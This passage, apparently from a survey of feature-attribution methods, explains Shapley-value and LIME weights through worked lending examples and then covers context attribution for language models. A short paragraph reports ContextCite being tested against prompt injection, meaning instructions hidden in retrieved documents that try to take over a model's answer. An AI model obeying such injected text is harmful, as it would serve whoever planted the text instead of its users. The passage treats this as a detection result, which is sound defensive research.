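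*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates a failure of consistency with two small decision trees that score a patient's risk. In the first, the score is 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The second adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, so cough matters more than in the first. The older Saabas method follows the patient's path from the top of the tree and credits each split with the change in the expected score. If every combination of symptoms is equally common, the weights for a patient with both symptoms are as follows.

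| | Saabas: fever | Saabas: cough | SHAP: fever | SHAP: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Second tree | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The Saabas weight for cough falls from 40 to 25 although cough has become more important. This happens because the first tree tests for fever first, the second tests for cough first, and the Saabas method uses only the order of the splits in each tree.

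Both papers also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 online participants and asked them to divide the 60 points between the average score of 20 and the patient's 80. An even split was the most common answer. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide a $5 prize that three men had won based on their best individual score. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In a third test, 30 people divided a sickness score between two interchangeable symptoms. Lundberg and Lee report much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the methods they compared it to. But most people would divide credit evenly between two interchangeable symptoms without any game theory, so the prize is the more demanding test. All three tests used models small enough to understand at a glance.

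### Making the calculation feasible

The exact formula requires the value of every possible set of features. The income classifier's thirteen inputs form 8,192 sets and can be ordered in more than six billion ways, and each added feature doubles the number of sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

The simplest remedy is to draw some orders at random and average what each feature adds across them. The estimates are right on average, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn. Datta and colleagues used sampling for their personal reports, which took 7 to 9 seconds for three of the four model types and about 42 minutes for the kernel SVM.

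Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with the method, estimates all the weights at once by linear regression. The analyst switches random sets of features on and off, records the model's average output for each set, and fits the additive formula *g* to the results. The fit has to be exact when no features are present and when all of them are. Every other set counts in proportion to

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ],

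where *k* is the number of features present and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or of nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these proportions, a regression on every possible set returns exactly the Shapley values.

For the old applicant with a low income, the output is 0.20 with no features present and 0 with both present, so the two weights must sum to −0.20. With only age present the output is 0.40, which would give age a weight of +0.20. With only income present it is 0, which would give income a weight of −0.20. These weights sum to 0, which is 0.20 too high. The regression splits the excess equally, lowering each weight by 0.10, to +0.10 for age and −0.30 for income.

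In practice, the analyst uses only a sample of the sets. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms on a small nonlinear example with known answers that the estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows. A common improvement is to pair every sampled set with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that this helps so much because it is equivalent to fitting a richer formula with a term for every pair of features. *PolySHAP* also cites a recent benchmark in which Kernel SHAP and random sampling of orders were still among the four most accurate estimators.

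Tree SHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, calculates Shapley values exactly for models built from decision trees, so sampling is unnecessary. It passes all the sets of features down each tree together and records what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each size of set, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. The time required grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each feature. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. The algorithm can handle one tree at a time and add up the results because the model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs and Shapley values satisfy additivity, the axiom that Datta, Sen and Zick had found unconvincing.

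Lundberg and colleagues also proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effects of features from their individual effects. For the young applicant with a low income, age and income each have an ordinary weight of −0.10, and these weights don't show that the two effects overlap. The interaction values are −0.20 for age alone, −0.20 for income alone and +0.20 for the two together. Either fact alone lowers the chance of a yes from 0.20 to 0, and the positive term corrects for counting that drop twice.

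### SHAP in 2025 and 2026

Tree SHAP soon became part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for building tree models, so users can get Shapley values without installing anything else. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes the SHAP package for Python as widely used, and Amoukou and Brunel, who are critical of the method, say the same of local Shapley values and LIME. These are researchers' impressions, and they don't show how many of the resulting lists reach applicants or patients.

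Much of the recent technical work is about speed. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports an algorithm for tree models that ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the standard one across all 12 of its benchmarks on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports another algorithm that was faster than the graphics-processor version of *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* in 17 of 18 comparisons. Gains of this size matter to a company that explains millions of predictions, but they don't change what the weights mean, because the algorithms calculate the same quantity.

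Kernel SHAP is also used outside machine learning. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) treats it as a way to divide responsibility for carbon emissions among the participants in an electricity system, which is much closer to the problem Shapley worked on in 1953.

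## Weights from a simple model fitted near one case

LIME fits the same kind of additive formula as Kernel SHAP, but for a different purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues want a short formula that approximates the model's predictions on inputs similar to the case, even if it is inaccurate for other inputs. Researchers call this formula a surrogate model, and LIME reports its coefficients as the weights.

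In one illustration, a model divides a plane into two regions along a winding border. A straight line can approximate the stretch of border nearest the case being explained, but not the whole border. The same line may be badly wrong for a case elsewhere, so each case needs its own surrogate.

### From a message to a list of words

Suppose a classifier labels messages "Christianity" or "Atheism", and a reader wants to know which words led it to label one message "Atheism".

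LIME first represents the message as a row of switches, one for each word. All of them are on for the original message, and turning one off removes its word. For a photograph, each switch controls a patch of pixels, and turning it off greys out the patch. For a table of numbers, LIME's published code divides each column into ranges, or bins, with four by default, each holding a quarter of the data. A switch is on when a value falls in the same bin as the value in the case being explained. The explanation therefore lists a feature such as "income between £20,000 and £30,000" instead of "income".

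LIME next makes altered copies of the message, randomly choosing for each one how many words to keep and then which ones. It turns each copy's row of switches back into a normal input, runs the classifier on it and records the probability of "Atheism". With more than two classes, LIME explains each one separately. For example, Google's Inception network gave one photograph the labels "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

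A copy with most of its words intact tells more about the original message than a copy with three words left. LIME therefore counts each copy in proportion to

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²),

where *D* is the distance between the copy *z* and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance zero counts fully, one at distance σ counts 0.37 as much, and one at distance 2σ counts only 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance for text, which depends on the proportions in which words occur, and the ordinary straight-line distance for images.

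The last step is the fit. In general form, LIME chooses the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), with *L* = Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]².

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a copy, *z*′ is the copy's row of switches, and *g*(*z*′) is the surrogate's prediction. The sum adds up the squared errors, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily. Ω penalizes complexity. For a word list, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* words and infinite otherwise.

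Finding the best *K* words exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of possible sets, so LIME approximates the choice with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty weakens, more words get nonzero coefficients, and LIME keeps *K* of them. It then refits the formula with only those words, using least squares without the Lasso penalty, and reports the new coefficients.

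The user chooses the switches, which determine what a weight can refer to; the kernel width, which determines how far from the case the surrogate has to approximate the model; *K*, which sets the length of the list; and the number of copies, which affects the random error in the weights and the running time. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

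### Three kernel widths for one applicant

The surrogate can be fitted by hand for the age-and-income classifier, which approves only old people with high incomes. Each feature has two values, so turning off "young" gives "old", and turning off "low income" gives "high income". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all four combinations occur equally often, the squared distance is the number of changed features, and the surrogate has a constant term, as it does in the published code. The samples for the young applicant with a low income are as follows, where *w* = exp(−1/σ²).

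| Sample | Features changed | Model's output | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old, low income | 1 | 0 | *w* |
| Young, high income | 1 | 0 | *w* |
| Old, high income | 2 | 1 | *w*² |

The weights of low and high incomes are in the ratio 1 to *w* among both the young and the old samples. Age and income are therefore unrelated in this weighted sample, so the coefficient for "young" is the weighted average output with "young" on minus the weighted average with it off. Both outputs are 0 when "young" is on. When it is off, the outputs are 0 and 1, with weights *w* and *w*², so their average is *w*² / (*w* + *w*²) = *w* / (1 + *w*). The coefficient is therefore −*w* / (1 + *w*), and the same steps give the same number for "low income".

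Without closeness weighting, *w* is 1 and each coefficient is −0.50. If σ² is 1, *w* is 0.37 and the coefficient is −0.27. If σ² is 0.5, *w* is 0.14 and the coefficient is −0.12. The same calculation gives the other applicants' coefficients.

| Applicant | No closeness weighting: age, income | σ² = 1: age, income | σ² = 0.5: age, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.88, 0.88 |
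| Old, low income | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.27, −0.73 | 0.12, −0.88 |
| Young, high income | −0.50, 0.50 | −0.73, 0.27 | −0.88, 0.12 |
| Young, low income | −0.50, −0.50 | −0.27, −0.27 | −0.12, −0.12 |

The classifier and its four outputs are the same in every column, and only the kernel width differs. As the kernel narrows, the weights in the last row shrink to a quarter of their size, while the approved applicant's weights grow. No conversion factor can therefore turn a list made with one width into a list made with another. The proportions within a list can also change. For an old applicant with a low income, age and income have weights of equal size in the first column, but in the last column income's weight is about seven times as large as age's.

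As the kernel narrows further, the weights for the young applicant with a low income approach zero, which matches the unary QII result. These weights correctly describe the model very close to the applicant, where changing one feature at a time has no effect. A wide kernel also includes the sample in which both features change, so each feature gets some weight. How much age mattered here therefore depends on how large a change one considers.

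LIME's weights also lack completeness. For the young applicant with a low income, they sum to −1.00, −0.54 or −0.24, depending on the width, instead of the −0.20 that completeness requires. The surrogate can even be wrong about the applicant, since without closeness weighting it predicts −0.25 when the model's output is 0.

### Tests against models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models that people can read. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 2,000 book reviews and, separately, 2,000 DVD reviews. Each model could use at most ten words from any one review. Because they could see which words the model had used, they could count how many also appeared in LIME's list of ten. LIME found over 90% of them for both types of model and both datasets.

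A rival method, which removed words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the prediction changed, did substantially worse on the decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that changing one feature at a time often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. Unary QII has the same weakness. LIME avoids it because its random samples remove many words together.

The result is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but the test was fairly easy. A logistic regression on the presence of words has almost the same form as LIME's surrogate. The list also had room for every word the model used, and the score didn't depend on the size or sign of the weights.

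Another of their simulations did depend on the weights. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether each prediction would change if those words were removed. A simulated reader then tried to judge this from the surrogate alone, by subtracting the weights of the marked words in the list. LIME gave the best results for all four types of classifier on both datasets. Some competing methods were at a disadvantage because they supplied no weights, so their simulated readers had to reject a prediction whenever any marked word appeared in the list.

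In the paper's most persuasive example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a real fault in a support vector machine they had trained to separate "Christianity" from "Atheism" in a well-known collection of newsgroup messages. The classifier was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing, but for one message LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Removing the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

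As in the patient ID example, the accuracy figure hid the fault, because the test messages shared these quirks. On web pages about the two subjects the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, which confirms that the list had pointed to a real weakness. (Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between classifiers with the help of such lists.)

### Where a linear surrogate fails

Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of their method. First, the switches may not capture what the model responds to. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Second, the model may be so nonlinear, even near the case, that no linear formula fits it well. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the samples and showing the result to the user.

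That would help, but a single number can mislead. For the young applicant with a low income, the surrogate accounts for 67% of the variation in the model's outputs without closeness weighting, 42% with σ² = 1 and 21% with σ² = 0.5. By this measure the fit gets worse as the kernel narrows, yet the typical error falls from 0.25 to 0.20 to 0.10. This happens because a narrow kernel gives most of the weight to samples where the output hardly varies, which leaves less variation to account for.

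The default treatment of numbers adds further complications. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed them mathematically in *Explaining the Explainer*, using a simplified version of LIME for tables of numbers that omits the selection of *K* features. They applied it to linear models, which make a good first test because a linear model's slopes are its obvious correct explanation.

They proved that with enough samples, each of LIME's coefficients approaches the product of two numbers. The first is the feature's slope in the model (its partial derivative). The second is the feature's average value among samples in the same bin as the case, minus its average among samples outside that bin, with samples nearer the case counting more. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so LIME correctly gives it a weight near zero.

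The multiplier is less desirable because it depends on where the case's value lies among the bins. In one experiment, the model was 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ and ignored eight other features. The two slopes are equal in size, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying too much on coefficient values like these.

They then reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, and the coefficient of *x*₂ fell to zero, although the model used *x*₂ as much as before. Their kernel divides the squared distance by twice the squared width. At 0.53, the closeness weights happen to centre the samples on the middle of the bin that contains the case's value of *x*₂, so the average inside the bin equals the average outside it and the multiplier is zero. A list made at that width would omit one of the only two features that matter.

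Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, repeated the analysis for the default code, again without feature selection. This code measures distance by counting how many features fall outside the case's bins. For linear models this changes the earlier result, because the kernel width no longer affects the weights, although the number of bins still does.

For example, a feature might be spread evenly between −10 and 10, with a value of 1 for the case being explained. With four bins, the case falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83. The multiplier is the difference, 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. With five bins, the case falls between −2 and 2, where the average is 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the multiplier is zero whatever the slope. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from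 four bins to five in an experiment with ten such features, all ten weights fell to nearly zero.

This example is extreme because the data are perfectly even and the case being explained lies in the centre of every feature. But many ordinary cases lie in the central bin, and a user who saw the empty-looking chart would have no reason to suspect the number of bins.

For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters again and can even reverse the sign of a feature's weight. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on wine data, one feature's weight went from negative to positive. They therefore recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory, which they give as √(0.75d) for d features. That default isn't very local, though. With four bins per feature, an average sample has three quarters of its features outside the case's bins, and by their formula it still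 counts 0.61 times as much as a sample with no feature changed.

Binning also means that two people whose values all fall in the same bins get the same list, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ. Someone with a value just across a bin boundary may get a very different list.

### Passages in a language model's prompt

A language model often answers a question using documents placed in its prompt, and a reader may want to know which passage led to a particular statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted LIME's approach to this question, which they call context attribution. Sentences in the prompt can be kept or removed, just as words in a message can.

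ContextCite removes random sentences from the documents and records the original answer's probability after each removal. The language model doesn't generate a new answer each time, but the user needs access to its probabilities. A linear formula can produce impossible probabilities, such as the −0.25 above, so ContextCite converts each probability *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value. It then fits a linear surrogate with Lasso and uses the coefficients as the sentences' scores.

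Lasso is useful here because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same procedure to single tokens (words or parts of words), notes that there can then be fewer altered prompts than sources. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered prompts were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear formula suited the case well.

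Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no closeness kernel. It draws all combinations of sentences with equal probability, so a typical altered prompt lacks about half the text. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite's surrogate as an approximation of leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one sentence from the full prompt. This description is accurate when sentences affect the answer independently. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, both leave-one-out scores are zero, but ContextCite gives each sentence some weight because some of its altered prompts lack both. For the young applicant with a low income, single changes likewise give weights of zero, while a regression without closeness weighting gives −0.50.

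Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. The surrogate also learns from random removals, so the second measure somewhat favours ContextCite.

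ContextCite was also tested on prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in the documents are meant to take over the model's answer. It ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This may be the task that suits it best, since a successful injection is a single passage with a large effect.

Answers that need several steps are harder to attribute. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) gives an example in which three sentences of the prompt are relevant. Scores that connected the answer directly to the prompt picked out only one of them, which wasn't enough to produce the answer. The paper's proposed graph method found all three. The example was chosen to illustrate the new method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The problem probably arises because the model writes down intermediate results before the final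 answer. When ContextCite scores a statement, it keeps the earlier part of the response in place, so a prompt sentence may no longer seem necessary if the model has already restated its content there.

A passage may also score low because the model already learned its content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of documentation that correctly says a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model already learned this, removing the passage barely changes the output, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer.

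To study this, Trinh and colleagues compared language models before and after further training on some of the relevant documents. They checked whether ContextCite and three other methods ranked the passages in the same order for both versions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 for Llama 3 8B. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned, and concluded that the methods can't do this.

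Whether the scores are unfaithful, as they claim, depends on the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want to know which text caused the answer, and they expect a statement drawn from what the model learned in training to have no source in the prompt. By that standard, a low score is correct for a passage the model didn't need. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the score that the passage is irrelevant, and a system that deletes the passage leaves nothing to check the answer against.

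Another of their tests is harder to dismiss because it used only the model without the further training. For Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's top three passages alone recovered 63% of the accuracy gained from the full context, and removing them eliminated 50% of that gain. The surrogate had found much of the useful evidence, but a reader who checked only those three passages would have missed a good deal of it.

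Researchers still use LIME as a baseline. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares its own surrogate with LIME on three language models, including the closed model GPT-4o mini. That surrogate is a network with 181 million parameters, which could represent interactions that a linear formula leaves out, but nobody can read its parameters as feature weights.

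Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the prompt interact. They instead estimate all the leave-one-out effects together. Their method gradually reduces the influence of parts of the prompt instead of deleting them, and uses the model's derivatives to predict the effect of removing them fully. The number of evaluations needed to bring every estimate within an error of about ε is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

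The guarantee holds with high probability and only for models that meet a stability condition, which limits how strongly the parts of the prompt can interact. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with it in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the model's internals. Because it estimates the effect of removing one part at a time, two sentences that state the same fact would both still score close to zero.

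## What a feature's weight is compared with

The weight an analyst gets for an applicant's income depends on what she replaces that income with. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, treat a set of Shapley weights as an explanation of why the model gave this output rather than its average output. They cite social science research which finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen.

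Whoever produces the explanation decides what the prediction is compared with by choosing the reference distribution, which is the population or set of values that supplies the replacements. The usual choice is everyone in the data, but this can mean comparing a prediction with a value the model never returns. For example, the age-and-income classifier returns only 0 or 1, and its average over the population is 0.20. Its weights for a refused applicant therefore explain why the applicant got 0 rather than 0.20.

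### One applicant, two first reasons

Suppose a lender calculates a score as

score = 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.25. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the lender refuses the loan.

The features in a linear formula don't interact, so the order in which an analyst replaces them doesn't affect their weights. If she draws the replacements independently of the applicant's other entries, each weight is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Compared with all applicants, income has a weight of 0.01 × (40 − 60) = −0.20 and debt has a weight of −0.02 × (20 − 15) = −0.10. The second row of the table compares the same applicant with those who only just pass.

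| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Weight of income | Weight of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | 15 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Applicants who just pass | 45 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The first reason for the refusal changes from income to debt when the applicant is compared with people who just pass instead of with the average applicant, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both lists of reasons are correct. The applicant earns much less than average, but only slightly less than people who just pass, and owes twice as much as they do. US credit rules accept either comparison, so a lender can often choose which of the two reasons to give.

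A third common reference is an input of all zeros. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient-based implementations use it as the baseline. Compared with someone who has no income and no debt, the applicant gets +0.40 for income, which now counts in their favour, and −0.40 for debt.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with every essay submitted. They tried this on a model that predicts loan defaults, trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave one high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for approval. Positive weights in the table raise that score.

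| Reference group | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Merrick and Taly say the first row would mislead a reader into thinking that credit score, income and the debt ratio were unimportant for the rejection. That is fair, but the effect is milder here than in the example with income and debt. Recently opened accounts come first in both rows, and the top two features are the same. How much the reference matters depends on how much the groups differ in the features the model uses.

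### What an average over references can hide

Merrick and Taly prove that when the analyst draws replacement values independently of the case, a feature's Shapley weight is the average of the weights she would get by comparing the case with each member of the reference group separately. Those separate weights can have opposite signs and cancel out.

In one test, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. The time of day had the largest weight in more than 60% of the separate comparisons. But its average weight was only 3, compared with 47 for temperature, because it raised the prediction when compared with some hours and lowered it when compared with others.

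The average is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 100 reference hours, the time of day got a weight of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Samples of 100 are probably common, because the published code for Kernel SHAP displays a warning when a user supplies more than 100 references.

Merrick and Taly address this by grouping references that lead to similar weights and reporting each group separately. In one example, a census income model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low score. Education's average weight was only −0.01, but its weight was +0.08 when the person was compared with 28% of the population and −0.47 when compared with another 2%.

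A reference distribution can also contain people unlike anyone in the data. Some methods draw values with equal probability from a feature's whole range. For the same person, this gave capital gain a weight of −0.79, while using the actual population gave it −0.03. More than 90% of people in the data, including this one, have no capital gain. Such a draw almost never lands on exactly zero, so the method compared this person with a group in which nearly everyone had a capital gain.

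### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

After choosing a reference population, the analyst still has to decide how to draw from it. Suppose she wants the model's output when she knows only that an applicant can lift heavy weights. She can draw the applicant's gender from the whole population, which is independent replacement (an intervention), or only from people who can lift heavy weights, which is conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only when the features are independent.

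Merrick and Taly show the difference with a version of the earlier moving-company example. In their population, 50% of applicants are men who can lift, 40% are men who can't, and 10% are women who can't. The model hires every man and no woman, so its average output is 0.90. Its output for a man who can lift is 1, so his weights must add up to the difference of 0.10.

With independent replacement, changing the lifting entry never changes the output, so lifting gets 0 and gender gets 0.10. With conditional replacement, an analyst who starts with lifting ability fills in the gender from people who can lift, all of whom are men. The expected output rises from 0.90 to 1, and learning the gender then adds nothing. If she starts with gender, gender gets the whole 0.10. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.05, so lifting receives half the credit even though the model never reads it. Someone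 checking this company for discrimination would see what looks like a partial strength requirement, although the company has none.

Independent replacement has a different fault, which appears if a second model hires every man and also any woman who can lift. The two models make the same decision about everyone in the population. Their weights for the man who can lift are as follows.

| Model | Independent replacement: gender, lifting | Conditional replacement: gender, lifting |
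|---|---|---|
| Hires men only | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Hires men and anyone who can lift | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The first column differs between the models only because independent replacement runs them on a woman who can lift, and the population contains no such person. Past applicants provide no examples of how a model should treat her, yet the model's output for her changes the weights for an ordinary male applicant.

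Some unrealistic inputs are impossible as well as rare. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, one of which is the product of the other two. A loan application might similarly list the monthly payment, the number of payments and the total to repay. If the analyst replaces only the total, she may give the model a loan of twelve £200 payments that add up to £9,000. Kumar and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's owner can exploit this dependence on unrealistic inputs to make a discriminatory model look harmless.

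### The case for intervening

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, defends independent replacement because it tests what an input causes the model to do. Conditional replacement relies on observing the input instead. Observing that an applicant can lift also reveals that the applicant is a man, so any change in the expected output may be due to gender. Entering "can lift" in the lifting field, by contrast, gives the model no information about gender.

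Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's weights by conditional replacement. Because conditional averages are hard to calculate, their Kernel SHAP code draws the values independently, which they presented as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the definition was mistaken and that independent replacement was the right method all along. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from "improving" the code by bringing it closer to the definition. They add that the SHAP package's code for tree models has since changed to independent replacement.

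They also ran experiments on linear models and took the correct weight to be the coefficient times the distance from the average, as in the example with income and debt. In one, they repeatedly picked four measurements from a dataset of smartphone movements and fitted a linear model that predicted one of them from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, independent replacement came much closer to the correct weights than conditional replacement did. But independent replacement is designed to calculate exactly that formula for a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how much the two methods' weights can differ on real data, but it can't show which method calculates the more useful weight.

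Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raise a more practical objection to conditional replacement. It requires other people who share the applicant's known values, and with continuous measurements there may be none. If every value in the applicant's record is unique, fixing any one of them leaves only that record in the sample. Whichever feature is fixed first is then credited with the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same weight, regardless of the model.

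Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional replacement on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each. Their linear model used only three of the measurements, but conditional replacement gave nonzero weights to the other seven. They also report that a tiny amount of random noise in the data would make all ten weights identical. An analyst can avoid this by also including patients with nearly the same values, but the weights then depend on how close the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

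Their broader objection is that the Shapley axioms don't specify how to remove a feature, so they think the uniqueness result gives no reason to choose one Shapley method over another.

One proposal is to compare the case with a single chosen baseline. The resulting weights are provably the only ones that satisfy a particular list of axioms about the model itself. For a rejected borrower, the suggested baseline has the same values as the borrower for everything the borrower cannot change, such as age. The explanation then gives weight only to features the borrower can control. This could help the borrower, but it would be a poor choice for an audit. Because the borrower and the baseline are the same age, age would get a weight of zero even if the lender's model relied on it heavily.

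Sundararajan and Najmi also object that averaging over a population can give unequal weights to features that the model treats identically. Merrick and Taly's tables contain a striking case, a model that hires only men who can lift. For a man who can lift, gender gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45 with independent replacement from the real population. With uniform draws, each gets 0.375. (Drawing gender and lifting ability from two different people gives 0.075 and 0.475. Merrick and Taly label that version QII, although the definition by Datta and colleagues takes all the replacement values from one person.)

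Janzing and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that unequal weights make sense because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. I find this convincing if the weights are meant to show what sets this applicant apart from the others. Nine in ten applicants are men but only half can lift, so being a man distinguishes him less than being able to lift. But weights measured against this population don't show how the formula treats the two features.

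### The case for conditioning, and its cost

The best argument for conditional replacement is that it can detect proxies. In the redlining example, the model uses only ZIP codes, but conditional replacement can still give race a substantial weight instead of zero, because knowing a person's race helps to predict the ZIP code and therefore the output. Kumar and colleagues connect this to earlier work on auditing for indirect influence, where such a result counts as a benefit. Merrick and Taly regard it as a flaw. For someone worried about redlining, a weight of zero is more misleading than a substantial one.

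Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the choice between the two methods as a "catch-22". Independent replacement relies on unrealistic inputs, while conditional replacement requires modeling how the features relate to one another for every possible set of known features, and most of that information isn't in the model being explained. The weights from conditional replacement also depend on which columns the analyst includes.

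For the old applicant with a high income, both methods give age 0.35 and income 0.45, because age and income are independent in that population. Suppose the lender's file has a second column that always contains the same income, and the classifier ignores it. With independent replacement, the copy gets zero and the other weights stay the same. With conditional replacement, knowing either income column is enough to know the other. Age then adds 0.20 in the third of the orders where it comes before both income columns, and 0.50 in the rest. Its weight is therefore 0.40, and the two income columns get 0.20 each.

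Age now ranks first because of a column that the classifier never reads. The two income weights add up to only 0.40, compared with the original 0.45. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column is a protected characteristic and the other is a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers just because one left out a column.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a possible fix by Frye and colleagues, who would average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second column is known to be derived from the first, it always comes later and gets a weight of zero. But the weights then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

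Amoukou and Brunel call this dispute "true to the data vs true to the model", citing Chen and colleagues (2020). Independent replacement is true to the model. It gives different weights for the two moving companies' models, which would treat a strong woman differently. Conditional replacement gives the same weights for both, since it is true to the data and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Independent replacement suits an auditor who wants to know what the software would do if an entry changed. Conditional replacement suits someone who wants to know what a person's characteristics reveal about the output, including through other features, provided there are enough data to estimate those relationships.

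### References closer to the case

Recent criticism has shifted to a problem that remains even when the features are independent and the two methods agree. Amoukou and Brunel consider models that use different features for different people. For example, a lender might score employees at 0.01 times their income and self-employed people at 0.01 times their savings, again in thousands. Half the applicants are employees, and one employee has savings 30 above average.

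That applicant's savings have no effect on the score, but they still get a weight of 0.075. In half of the orders, savings come before employment status, when the analyst is still averaging over both kinds of applicant, so they add half of 0.30, or 0.15. In the other half, they add nothing. The weight is the average of 0.15 and 0.

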